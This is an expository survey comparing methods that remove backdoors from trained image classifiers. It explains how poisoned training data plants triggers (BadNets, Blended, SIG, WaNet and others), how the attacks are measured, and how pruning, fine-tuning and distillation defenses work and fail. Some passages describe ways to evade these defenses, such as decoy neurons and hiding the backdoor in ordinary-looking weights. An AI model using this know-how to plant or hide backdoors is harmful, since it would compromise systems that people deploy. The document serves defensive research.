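# Comparing defenses that remove backdoors from trained image classifiers

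## Backdoored image classifiers and the task of repairing them

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. A backdoored image classifier does this normally unless a picture contains a particular signal, the trigger, in which case it outputs a class that an attacker chose in advance, the target class. Backdoor mitigation, or backdoor removal, means changing such a model after training so that its trigger no longer works, while the model keeps its ordinary accuracy. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defenses published between 2018 and 2025 and found test conditions so different that readers can hardly compare the results.

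### How poisoned data plants a backdoor

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg showed in *BadNets* (2017) that a yellow sticker on a stop sign can make a backdoored network classify it as a speed-limit sign. Their network finds and classifies U.S. traffic signs in photographs taken from a car. Its dataset had 8,612 images in three classes: stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs. To plant the backdoor, they copied training photographs of stop signs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note near the bottom of each sign, and changed the label from "stop" to "speed limit". Then they trained the network on both the original and the altered pictures.

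The attack requires no change to the training procedure. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce its errors over all the images. A doctored stop sign differs from other stop signs only in its yellow square and its false label, so the easiest way to reduce errors on the doctored images is to learn a rule that links the square to that label. Gu and colleagues found something like this rule in their traffic-sign networks: a few groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer were active when the trigger was present and inactive otherwise. Much of the later work on cutting backdoors out of networks starts from that observation.

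The backdoored network classified 90.3% of the stop signs with a yellow square as speed-limit signs. On ordinary photographs its average accuracy was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the backdoor, so a customer who tested it on held-out pictures would have had little reason to reject it. Accuracy on genuine speed-limit signs fell further, from 88.3% to 82.9%, but a gain on warning signs offset most of that drop in the average. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified a photograph of it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

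The poisoning ratio is the share of training images to which the attacker added the trigger. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a software benchmark that runs attacks against defenses under the same conditions, used ratios from 0.1% to 10%. In a training set of 50,000 images, that is 50 to 5,000 poisoned images.

### The attacks that recur in the comparisons

Large comparisons use much the same attacks. These differ in how much of the image the trigger covers, whether every image gets the same trigger, and what the attacker must control. In a data-poisoning attack, the attacker slips images into a dataset that someone else uses for training. In an outsourced-training attack, the attacker trains the model and hands it over, as could a dishonest cloud provider or anyone who uploads a model for others to download. This attacker can adjust the trigger and the weights together.

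The benchmarks' version of BadNets stamps a small patch, such as a 3×3 white square, on a fixed spot in the image. Blended faintly mixes an entire second picture into the original. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) used a Hello Kitty cartoon or random noise as the second picture. They computed each pixel as $\alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$, where $k$ is the pixel value in the second picture, $x$ is the value in the original image and $\alpha$ is the blending strength. In their face-recognition experiments, 115 blended images were enough for the trigger to work more than 80% of the time, with a full dataset of some 600,000 photographs.

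The LF ("low frequency") attack was designed to avoid a flaw that made earlier triggers easy to detect. In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) found that existing triggers left abrupt pixel-to-pixel changes, which natural images rarely have, and that a simple detector could use these changes to catch 98.5% of triggered images. They therefore built a trigger that passes through a smoothing filter at every step of its design, so that it spreads over the whole image and leaves no abrupt changes.

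All of these attacks put false labels on the poisoned images, so a person checking the training data may notice a frog labeled "bird". Two others on the list keep the labels correct. SIG adds a faint signal to images of the target class only. In *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019) used sinusoidal stripes for traffic signs and a gentle ramp in brightness for handwritten digits. The label-consistent attack builds on the finding that a small corner patch on correctly labeled images has very little effect, because the network can classify those images well without it. In *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019) therefore first distorted the images just enough to make them hard to classify, so that the patch was the easiest thing to learn.

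The remaining attacks vary the trigger from picture to picture. SSBA, the sample-specific backdoor attack from *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020), uses an encoder network to hide the same short text string in each image as invisible noise that depends on the image. The attack in *Input-Aware Dynamic Backdoor Attack* (2020) trains a generator that draws a separate pattern for every image. Its training also includes images that carry another image's pattern and keep their correct labels, so that each pattern works only on its own image. WaNet warps the whole picture, as if it were printed on rubber, instead of adding a pattern. BPP lays a barely perceptible pattern over the image.

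| Attack | Trigger covers | Same trigger in every image | Attacker controls | Labels of poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | small patch | yes | data | changed |
| Label-consistent | small patch | yes | data | kept |
| Blended | whole image | yes | data | changed |
| SIG | whole image | yes | data | kept |
| LF | whole image | yes | data | changed |
| SSBA | whole image | no | data | changed |
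| Input-Aware | small patch | no | whole training run | changed |
| WaNet | whole image | no | whole training run | changed |
| BPP | whole image | no | whole training run | changed |

This grouping follows Wu and colleagues. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues, 2024), a survey with its own large set of experiments, omits the label-consistent attack but otherwise agrees with them on coverage, control and dependence on the image. It uses different terms, calling WaNet and BPP "dynamic" where Wu and colleagues call them "static".

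An attack that keeps labels correct can only use images of the target class, which caps its poisoning ratio. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images in each of its ten classes, so at a ratio of 10% SIG has marked every image in the target class. With a hundred equal classes, the cap would be 1%. Barni and colleagues warned that marking too many images makes the network rely on the signal and neglect the real features of the class. Marking too few also fails. On handwritten digits, their attack weakened quickly once they marked less than a fifth of the class. SIG and BadNets may therefore not be comparable at the same poisoning ratio.

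### What the defender has to work with

In the repair task, the defender receives the victim model with all its weights and a small set of clean, correctly labeled images, whose size is called the clean data budget. The defender has no triggered images and knows neither the trigger nor the target class. Dunnett and colleagues tried budgets of 2, 10 and 100 images per class, or 20 to 1,000 images in total on CIFAR-10. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, the defenses based on fine-tuning (further training of the victim model) used 5% of the training set, or 2,500 images. Even the largest of these budgets is far too small to train a good replacement from scratch.

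Other kinds of defense step in at other moments, and most of them need things that this defender lacks.

- **Filtering the training data.** Someone who still holds the dataset can look for poisoned images before training. Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images and ran it over a set of 50,000 in which they had poisoned 100. Among the 300 images that fit their labels worst, about 20 were poisoned.
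- **Training safely on poisoned data.** These methods replace ordinary training with a procedure in several steps, which tries to separate out suspicious images while the model learns from the rest.
- **Detecting a backdoored model.** A detector inspects a finished model and returns a verdict. Neural Cleanse, for instance, searches for each class in turn for a small pattern that would push any image into that class, and flags a class whose pattern is abnormal.
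- **Rejecting triggered inputs.** A filter of this kind watches the model in use. The method STRIP overlays other pictures on each incoming image; if the prediction hardly moves, a trigger is probably dictating it.

Someone who downloads a model from the internet cannot filter its training data or redo its training. They can use a detector to decide whether to discard the model, or an input filter to protect it while leaving the backdoor in place. Mitigation aims to remove the backdoor so that they can keep the model. These categories overlap in practice. Neural Cleanse, for example, repairs the models it flags, so it also appears in comparisons of mitigation methods. Nearly 60% of the defenses that Abad and colleagues surveyed work on models after training, and these include both detectors and repair methods.

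### Three measurements

Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, trigger-free test images that the model classifies correctly. The other two basic measurements use test images to which the experimenter has added the trigger. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share that the model assigns to the target class, and robust accuracy is the share that it assigns to their true class. Dunnett and colleagues call the latter recovery accuracy. Write $f$ for the model, $T(x)$ for image $x$ with the trigger added, $y$ for the true class and $t$ for the target class. Then

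$$\text{ASR} = \Pr[f(T(x)) = t \mid y \neq t]$$

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \Pr[f(T(x)) = y \mid y \neq t]$$

The condition $y \neq t$ excludes images that already belong to the target class, because classifying them as that class is not a success for the attacker. It also guarantees that ASR and robust accuracy add up to at most 1, since the model gives one answer per image and that answer cannot match both the true class and the target class when they differ. The remainder is the share of triggered images that the model assigns to some third class. Without the condition, the sum could exceed 1. On CIFAR-10, where each class contains a tenth of the test images, a flawless model with no backdoor would have an ASR of 10% and a robust accuracy of 100%.

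This example compares two hypothetical repairs of the same victim model on 1,000 photographs of stop signs with the yellow square, where the target class is speed limit.

| | Read as speed limit | Read as stop | Read as warning | ASR | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 900 | 80 | 20 | 90% | 8% |
| After repair A | 50 | 850 | 100 | 5% | 85% |
| After repair B | 50 | 450 | 500 | 5% | 45% |

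The repairs are equally good by attack success rate (ASR). After repair B, however, the sticker still makes the model misread more than half of the stop signs, although the attacker can no longer choose which wrong answer it gives. Clean accuracy must be reported alongside both numbers. A network so badly damaged that it called every sign a stop sign would score 0% ASR and 100% accuracy on these 1,000 photographs, and only a test on ordinary signs would expose the damage. For this reason, some studies combine the loss of clean accuracy and the fall in ASR into a single score.

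Experimenters can compute all three measurements because they planted the trigger. A real defender can compute only clean accuracy, as Dunnett and colleagues point out, and so cannot adjust a defense's settings by checking whether the backdoor is gone.

### Datasets and networks

CIFAR-10, the usual starting point, has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32×32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplanes and frogs. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in 100 classes. GTSRB has 39,209 training images of German traffic signs in 43 classes. Tiny ImageNet has 100,000 training images of 64×64 pixels in 200 classes. ImageNet-1K has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

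What counts as good clean accuracy depends heavily on the dataset. When Wu and colleagues trained the same network design without any attack, it reached 93.65% on CIFAR-10, 70.97% on CIFAR-100, 98.11% on GTSRB and 57.81% on Tiny ImageNet. A repaired model with a clean accuracy of 55% would be about 3 percentage points below this baseline on Tiny ImageNet, but about 39 points below it on CIFAR-10.

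That design was PreAct-ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network with shortcuts that let signals skip layers. It or the closely related ResNet-18 appears in all three of the large comparisons named here, as does VGG-19, an older and plainer stack of convolutional layers. DenseNet-121 feeds the output of each layer to the later layers in the same block. EfficientNet-B3 and MobileNetV3-Large are convolutional networks designed to use less computation, and MobileNetV3-Large is intended for phones. ConvNeXt-tiny is a more recent convolutional network that borrows features from transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. ViT-B/16 is a transformer that cuts the image into squares of 16×16 pixels and processes them as a sequence, so it has few convolutional filters for a defense to remove.

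## Defenses that prune the network

Pruning a network means deleting some of its parts. Engineers first did this to make networks smaller and faster. As a backdoor defense, pruning assumes that the backdoor occupies a separable set of parts, so a defender who finds them can delete them with little loss of clean accuracy.

In a convolutional network, these parts are usually filters. A filter slides over its input and outputs a map, called a channel. The map's values, called activations, show how strongly each spot in the input matches a pattern the filter learned in training. Papers on backdoors use "filter", "channel" and "neuron" almost interchangeably. Deleting a filter means setting its weights to zero.

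### Whether a backdoor has its own neurons

An experimenter who knows the trigger can test the hypothesis directly. Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, fed a network the same images with and without the trigger and measured how much the output of each channel changed. They call the average the trigger-activated change (TAC):

$$\text{TAC}_k = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \lVert F_k(x) - F_k(T(x)) \rVert_2$$

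Here $D$ is a set of test images, $F_k(x)$ is the output of channel $k$ for image $x$, and $T(x)$ is the same image with the trigger. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) reports that pruning the neurons with the highest TAC values erased the backdoors of ten attacks while performance on clean images stayed good. Pruning very few neurons can be enough. In *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, Li, Lyu and colleagues (2023) removed 41 of the roughly 4,800 neurons in a ResNet-18, which reduced the ASR of BadNets from 100% to 0.20%.

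Some of the evidence against a clean separation comes from the same measurements. Dunnett and colleagues point out that most filters in Zheng and colleagues' plots respond at least a little to the trigger, and that the filters don't form two distinct clusters. They conclude that pruning may not be the best strategy. The ten-attack result shows that a workable cut-off can still exist, but only when neurons are ranked by TAC. A defender doesn't have the trigger needed to compute TAC and must rank neurons by a substitute. Without a gap between the backdoor neurons and the rest, a small error in the ranking either leaves part of the backdoor in place or reduces accuracy. Pruning defenses differ mainly in the substitute they use.

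### Fine-pruning

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, used inactivity as the substitute. A network that learns a backdoor without losing accuracy must have had spare capacity, they reasoned, so the backdoor should sit in neurons that ordinary images leave dormant. Their defense has four steps:

1. Run clean images through the network and record the average activation of each filter in the last convolutional layer.
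2. Delete the filter with the lowest average and measure accuracy on held-out clean images.
3. Repeat until accuracy falls below a set limit.
4. Fine-tune the pruned network on clean images to recover the lost accuracy.

In a toy example, a network's last layer has six filters. The network starts with 95% clean accuracy and a 99% attack success rate (ASR), and the lowest clean accuracy the defender will accept is 91%.

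| Filter cut | Average activation, clean images | Average activation, triggered images (unknown to the defender) | Clean accuracy after cut | ASR after cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.00 | 0.00 | 95% | 99% |
| B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 95% | 99% |
| C | 0.02 | 3.1 | 95% | 60% |
| D | 0.05 | 2.6 | 94% | 4% |
| E | 0.90 | 0.80 | 88% | 4% |
| F | 1.40 | 1.30 | not cut | not cut |

Filters A and B do nothing for either task, so cutting them changes nothing. C and D carry the backdoor, so cutting them removes it. Cutting E takes accuracy below the limit, so the defender puts E back, stops pruning, and fine-tunes what remains, E and F. Liu and colleagues saw the same three phases in real networks, where the first phase was long and ASR dropped sharply only after they had removed 68% to 82% of the neurons in the layer.

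Suppose instead that the trigger works by raising F's activation from 1.4 to 6. F is last in the ranking, so the defender stops before reaching it and the backdoor survives. Liu and colleagues built an attack that exploits this weakness. The attacker trains a clean network, prunes its dormant neurons, trains the backdoor into the neurons that remain, and then puts the pruned neurons back as decoys. In their face-recognition network, pruning alone lowered the ASR of this attack only after clean accuracy had fallen below 23%.

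Fine-tuning handles this case because clean images retrain neurons that serve both tasks. It leaves dormant backdoor neurons untouched, since gradient descent, the standard training procedure, changes the weights only of neurons that at least one training image activates. In a network that recognizes spoken digits, fine-tuning alone reduced the ASR of an ordinary backdoor from 77% to 43.5%, and fine-pruning reduced it to 2%. Against the decoy attack, fine-pruning reduced ASR from 78% to 0%. Fine-pruning was less effective on traffic signs, where ASR was still 29% for the ordinary attack and 37% for the decoy attack. The traffic-sign attacks were untargeted, however, so any wrong answer counted as a success.

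The two tasks can share neurons even if the attacker uses no decoys. In spiking networks, which compute with discrete pulses, *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) found that pruning dormant neurons barely affected a backdoor planted with correctly labeled data, because the trigger relied on neurons that clean inputs already activated. The experiment omitted fine-tuning, so it tested only the pruning half of the defense.

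### Adversarial neuron pruning

In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) looked for sensitive neurons instead of inactive ones. They slightly rescaled every neuron's weights and bias, choosing the changes that most increased the network's loss (the error that training minimizes) on clean images. Backdoored networks made more errors than an ordinary network under changes of the same size, and they assigned most of the misclassified images to the target class, although no image carried a trigger. Their explanation is that a backdoor neuron outputs nearly zero on clean images, but a modest change to its weights or bias can activate it.

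Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) searches for neurons that the network is better off without when such changes are possible. It gives each neuron a mask value between 0 and 1 and solves

$$\min_{0 \le m_k \le 1} \; \alpha\, L(m \odot w,\ b) + (1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{worst}}(m)$$

where the worst-case loss is

$$L_{\text{worst}}(m) = \max_{|\delta_k|,\, |\xi_k| \le \epsilon} L\big((m+\delta) \odot w,\ (1+\xi) \odot b\big)$$

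- $w$ and $b$ are the weights and biases of all the neurons, and the index $k$ picks out one neuron.
- $L$ is the average loss on the defender's clean images.
- $m$ is the mask. A value of 1 keeps a neuron's weights as they are, and 0 removes them.
- $\odot$ multiplies all the weights of a neuron, or its bias, by the number for that neuron.
- $\delta$ and $\xi$ are the relative changes to the weights and biases.
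- $\epsilon$ is the budget, the largest change allowed.
- $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the loss without the changes and the loss with them.

The inner maximum finds the most damaging changes within the budget. The outer minimum finds a mask that keeps the loss low with and without them. Wu and Wang used $\epsilon = 0.4$, so a neuron with a mask value of 1 can operate at 0.6 to 1.4 times its original weights. Lowering the mask value to 0.2 reduces the upper limit to 0.6, which may be too weak to activate a backdoor neuron. If a neuron helps classify clean images, lowering its mask value increases the first term, so the minimization tends to raise the value again.

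In practice the method alternates between the two problems:

1. Set every mask value to 1.
2. Take a batch of clean images, draw random changes within the budget, and move them one step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Move the mask one step in the direction that lowers the whole expression.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, 2,000 times in the original experiments.
5. Delete every neuron whose mask value is below a threshold, originally 0.2, and return the others to full strength.

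ANP leaves the biases unchanged and does no fine-tuning after pruning. Batch normalization shifts and rescales the values in each channel to a standard mean and spread, which cancels the effect of multiplying a neuron's weights and bias by the same factor. In networks that use it, ANP therefore perturbs and masks the learned scale and shift that follow the normalization.

Wu and Wang tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and 500 clean images. They used five attacks, one in two versions, and averaged the results over five runs.

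| Attack | ASR before | ASR after fine-pruning | ASR after ANP | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after ANP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.97% | 5.34% | 0.45% | 93.73% | 90.20% |
| Blended | 100.0% | 65.39% | 0.46% | 94.82% | 93.44% |
| Input-Aware, one target class | 98.49% | 20.73% | 0.88% | 93.89% | 92.62% |
| Input-Aware, a different target for each class | 92.88% | 32.36% | 0.86% | 94.10% | 92.79% |
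| Label-consistent | 99.94% | 3.40% | 3.98% | 93.78% | 92.67% |
| SIG | 94.26% | 0.32% | 0.28% | 93.64% | 93.40% |

ANP lowered clean accuracy by 1.47 percentage points on average. Plain fine-tuning with a high learning rate (large weight changes at each step) was almost as effective at removing backdoors but lowered clean accuracy by 7.04 points. Fine-pruning did worst on the Blended and Input-Aware attacks. It prunes only the last convolutional layer, while ANP can prune neurons anywhere in the network.

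In another experiment relevant to the separability hypothesis, Wu and Wang learned the mask without any perturbation, and no mask value came close to zero. Pruning more than 5% of the neurons in order of mask value lowered ASR but also reduced accuracy, because the backdoor neurons were still mixed with useful ones. Perturbation improves the ranking only up to a point. Against Blended, with $\epsilon = 0.4$, searching for the worst perturbation in one step left an ASR of 0.46%, while searching in ten steps left 31.34%. Some neurons are sensitive even in ordinary networks, and Wu and Wang argue that such strong perturbation makes too many neurons sensitive for ANP to pick out the backdoor ones.

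Thresholds between 0.2 and 0.5 worked for all four network designs that Wu and Wang tried, but the right fraction of neurons to cut differed between designs. A benchmark's choice between these two cutting rules can therefore affect ANP's score.

ANP assumes that backdoor neurons are unusually easy to activate with clean images. An attack can violate this assumption by giving triggered images nearly the same internal features as clean ones. When Li and colleagues tested such a feature-collision attack, ANP reduced its ASR only from 100% to 74.75%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.67% to 81.97%. They suspect that perturbation cannot locate the backdoor neurons when clean and triggered features overlap this closely. ANP can also fail when clean data is scarce. Dunnett and colleagues cite a CIFAR-10 analysis in which it became ineffective with fewer than 100 clean images.

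### Suspicious weights and suspicious statistics

Channel Lipschitz pruning (CLP), from Zheng and colleagues' paper on channel Lipschitzness, uses no images at all. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that caused it. A small trigger changes the network's answer completely, so the authors expected some channels to amplify it strongly, and such channels should have unusually large weights. For channel $k$ in layer $l$, they bound the constant by

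$$\lVert F_k^{(l)} \rVert_{\text{Lip}} \le \lVert \mathbf{w}_k^{(l)} \rVert_{\text{Lip}} \prod_{i=1}^{l-1} \sigma(\mathbf{W}^{(i)})$$

where $\mathbf{w}_k^{(l)}$ holds the channel's own weights and $\sigma(\mathbf{W}^{(i)})$ is the most that the weights of layer $i$ can stretch any input. All channels in a layer share the product on the right, so it is enough to compare their own weights. CLP deletes every channel whose value is more than $u$ standard deviations above the mean of its layer, with $u = 3$ on CIFAR-10. If the mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.2, it deletes the channels above 1.6.

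Across seven attacks on CIFAR-10, CLP lowered the average ASR from 98.72% to 2.81% and reduced clean accuracy by 0.67 points. It ran in 2.87 seconds on an ordinary processor. Its margin was narrowest against the label-consistent attack, where lowering $u$ reduced ASR only shortly before it reduced accuracy. "Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness" suggests that the backdoor channels in that network were less clear outliers.

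CLP should fail when the response to the trigger is spread over many channels, or when the attacker keeps the weights within the normal range. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* introduces an attack that hides the backdoor in the weights as well as in the image. Defenses that inspect weights are less effective against this attack than against the ten older attacks.

Batch-norm-statistics pruning (BNP) compares two sets of statistics for each filter. During training, batch normalization records the mean and variance of each channel for later use. If the training data contained triggered images, the recorded values describe a mixture of clean and triggered images. In *Pre-activation Distributions Expose Backdoor Neurons* (2022), Zheng, Tang and colleagues therefore ran a few clean images through the network and looked for channels where the new statistics disagreed with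 the recorded ones. They measured the disagreement with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. For two bell curves it is

$$D = \log\frac{\tilde\sigma}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu - \tilde\mu)^2}{2\tilde\sigma^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation on clean images, and $\tilde\mu$ and $\tilde\sigma$ are the recorded ones. BNP then deletes outliers within each layer by the same rule as CLP.

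This depends on the poisoning ratio. Suppose a filter's output averages 0 on clean images and 5 on triggered ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. At a poisoning ratio of 10%, batch normalization records a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 3.25, and $D$ is about 0.28. At 1%, it records a mean of 0.05 and a variance of about 1.25, and $D$ is about 0.012, which is much easier to mistake for random variation among a few clean images.

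BNP thus assumes that triggered images shift the average of some channels far from normal, and Zheng and colleagues state that it works only when this holds. Ten clean images were enough to defend against BadNets, Blended and the label-consistent attack. Refool, which uses a reflection as its trigger, required more, possibly because its clean and triggered distributions are closer together. Dunnett and colleagues also object that the BNP paper plots the mismatch for only one backdoor filter and does not show that backdoor filters separate from normal ones in every layer. An attacker who controls the whole training run could presumably defeat BNP by recomputing the recorded statistics on clean images before handing over the model.

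### Unlearning and filtering

Reconstructive neuron pruning (RNP) exposes the backdoor by first removing the network's ability to do its ordinary task. Li and colleagues train the network on clean images to raise its loss until it does no better than guessing. The backdoor largely survives because clean images do not activate it, and the damaged network tends to assign every image to the target class. They then freeze the damaged weights and learn a mask value between 0 and 1 for each filter to restore as much accuracy as possible. Filters that push images toward the target class hinder this recovery, so their mask values should fall. Finally, they delete the filters with low mask values from the original network.

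In RNP, reverse training changes individual weights, while recovery can only scale whole filters up or down. If recovery could also change individual weights, it would undo the damage and reveal nothing. Li and colleagues tested RNP against 12 attacks on CIFAR-10 with 500 clean images, and it lowered the average ASR from 96.34% to 5.03%. Against the feature-collision attack that defeated ANP, it lowered the ASR to 1.80%.

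RNP assumes that the network can lose its ordinary task while keeping the backdoor, which requires the two to use largely different weights. Li and colleagues report that RNP has difficulty at poisoning ratios of 1% or less, where the backdoor is harder to distinguish from clean features, and on lightweight networks such as EfficientNet. In some cases, clean accuracy also fell from nearly 90% to below 30% when RNP used 5,000 clean images instead of 500. They suspect that the network can confuse complex triggers with clean features, so unlearning on more clean images makes RNP more likely to prune useful neurons by accident. Dunnett and colleagues add that the RNP paper does not check across varied settings whether the damaged network favors the target class.

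In the neural polarizer defense (NPD), Zhu, Wei and colleagues (*Neural Polarizer*, 2023) insert one small layer into the victim model and train only that layer, without deleting or changing any of the original weights. The layer outputs weighted mixtures of its input channels and initially passes them through unchanged. Training should make it block the trigger's features and let the others through. Dunnett and colleagues group NPD loosely with pruning for this reason.

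Without a trigger to train on, NPD makes a substitute for each clean image $x$. It takes the wrong class to which the network gives the highest score, $y'$, as its guess at the target class. It then searches for a small change to the image that pushes the network toward that class:

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \rho} \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}\big(\hat f(x + \delta),\, y'\big)$$

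Here $\hat f$ is the network with the new layer, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss, and $\rho$ limits the change's size in the norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_p$. The new layer then learns to give both $x$ and $x + \delta^*$ their correct label and to make $y'$ unlikely for the altered image. The method repeats the search as the layer improves.

This approach requires less of the network than deleting filters does. Because the layer mixes channels, the trigger's features don't have to fill whole channels, as long as some combination of channels separates them from the object's features. But it requires more of the trigger, which has to resemble a small, bounded change to the image. A trigger that alters the image heavily, or moves its parts around as a warp does, may have effects that the substitutes never reproduce. The guess at the target class is also uncertain, and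 Dunnett and colleagues note that Zhu and colleagues do not measure how often it is right. A successor, *Class-Conditional Neural Polarizer* (2025), feeds the backdoored model's own prediction into the filter. On a triggered image, that prediction is normally the target class, which is the class the filter needs to guard against.

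## Defenses that retrain the network

A defender can also keep every part of the network and change its weights through further training. The defender then doesn't have to decide which filters belong to the backdoor. The difficulty is training the network to stop responding to a trigger that the defender has never seen.

### Plain fine-tuning

The simplest defense is to continue ordinary training on clean images. This could work because networks tend to lose abilities that new training data doesn't use (catastrophic forgetting), and clean images never activate the backdoor. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021) suggest another reason in *Neural Attention Distillation*. Training programs usually vary each image, for instance by shifting it and filling the gap with black pixels. The black edges may resemble a trigger that is a black-and-white patch, so the network is trained on something like the trigger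 with correct labels.

The main obstacle to retraining is that the backdoored network already classifies clean images very well. The loss on one image is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives to the correct class, and the gradient with respect to that class's logit is $p-1$. The gradient's size falls from 0.5 at $p = 0.5$ to 0.01 at $p = 0.99$, so retraining barely changes the weights of a network that already fits its training images this closely.

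In *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a PreAct-ResNet18 that had a Blended backdoor, using 5% of the clean CIFAR-10 training images for 100 epochs (passes through the data). The attack success rate (ASR) fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%. In the last convolutional layer, the size of most neurons' weights barely changed. The gradients were small, and they were no larger for the neurons most closely tied to the backdoor, those with a high trigger-activated change (TAC), than for the others.

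The same recipe reduced the ASR of BadNets to 1.70% and that of WaNet to 1.26%, so plain fine-tuning can work. Its results depend on the learning rate, the number of epochs and the network, however, and a score means little without them. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues fine-tuned four BadNets models for one epoch, and ASR stayed above 93% in all of them. Against the label-consistent attack, Zhu and colleagues reduced ASR to 10.76%, while Li and colleagues, who used a smaller network and ten epochs, still had an ASR of 75.08%.

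### FT-SAM: fine-tuning from a worse position

FT-SAM makes fine-tuning move further by computing each training step at a deliberately damaged version of the network. It adapts sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change a little. Zhu and colleagues, whose paper also introduced the defense effectiveness rating (DER), solve

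$$\min_{w} \; \max_{\lVert T_w^{-1}\epsilon \rVert_2 \le \rho} \; L(w+\epsilon)$$

Here $L$ is the average loss on the clean images, $w$ holds the network's weights, $\epsilon$ is a change to them and $\rho$ is the budget for that change. $T_w$ is a diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values, which gives large weights a larger share of the budget. Each training step has four parts:

1. Take a batch of clean images and compute the gradient $g$ of the loss.
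2. Shift the weights in the direction that most increases the loss, by $\epsilon = \rho\, T_w^2 g \,/\, \lVert T_w g \rVert_2$.
3. Compute the gradient again at the shifted weights.
4. Return to the original weights and use the second gradient to update them.

The shifted network makes more errors on clean images, so the second gradient can be large where the first was close to zero.

If a network has two weights, 0.1 and 2, with equal gradients, the formula shifts the first by about $0.005\rho$ and the second by about $2\rho$, 400 times as much. Zhu and colleagues weight the shift this way because neurons with large weights tended to have high TAC values. In their Blended example, the gradients became larger for the neurons most involved in the backdoor. ASR fell to 4.91%, and clean accuracy was 92.44%, almost the same as after plain fine-tuning.

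ANP also searches for the most damaging change to the weights, but uses the result to choose which neurons to delete, whereas FT-SAM retrains them all. Dunnett and colleagues are concerned that the budget $\rho$ limits each perturbation but not how far the weights drift over many steps, and that a perturbation estimated from a few clean images may fit those images too closely. FT-SAM is also likely to target the backdoor less accurately when an attacker keeps the backdoor's weights at ordinary sizes.

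FST, another defense in Dunnett and colleagues' comparison, forces a large change more directly. It replaces the final classification layer's weights with random values, then fine-tunes the whole network while penalizing similarity between the new final layer and the old one.

### Neural attention distillation

Distillation trains one network, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. Companies use it to compress large models into small ones. Neural attention distillation (NAD) uses it to pass on ordinary image recognition without the backdoor:

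1. Copy the victim model and fine-tune the copy on the clean images. This copy is the teacher, and its weights stay fixed from here on.
2. Use the original victim as the student, and run the same clean images through both networks.
3. At several depths, compress the activations of each network into an attention map, which shows where in the image the network responds most.
4. Train the student to classify the images correctly and to match the teacher's maps.

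For a layer with $C$ channels, the map that worked best for Li and colleagues adds up the squared activations at each position:

$$\mathcal{A}(F) = \sum_{i=1}^{C} |F_i|^2$$

where $F_i$ is the output of channel $i$. Take a layer with two channels and four positions. The teacher and the student differ only in how the second channel responds at the bottom right.

| Position | Teacher's channels | Teacher's map | Student's channels | Student's map |
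|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Top right | 1, 1 | 2 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| Bottom left | 1, 1 | 2 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| Bottom right | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 2 | 4 |

The loss compares the maps after scaling each to length 1:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NAD}} = \left\lVert \frac{\mathcal{A}(F_T)}{\lVert \mathcal{A}(F_T)\rVert_2} - \frac{\mathcal{A}(F_S)}{\lVert \mathcal{A}(F_S)\rVert_2} \right\rVert_2$$

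where $F_T$ and $F_S$ are the layer's activations in the teacher and the student. The teacher's map has length 3 and becomes (0.33, 0.67, 0.67, 0). The student's has length 5 and becomes (0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.8). The distance between them is about 0.89, and most of it comes from the bottom-right corner. Training can reduce it by weakening the student's response there. The full objective is the usual classification loss plus $\beta$ times the sum of these distances over all the chosen depths.

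Li and colleagues argue that the map can reach backdoor neurons even when clean images don't activate them, because it combines all the channels. The argument works for neurons that respond weakly to clean images, but a neuron that outputs exactly zero on every clean image gets no correction, because the derivative of a squared activation is proportional to the activation.

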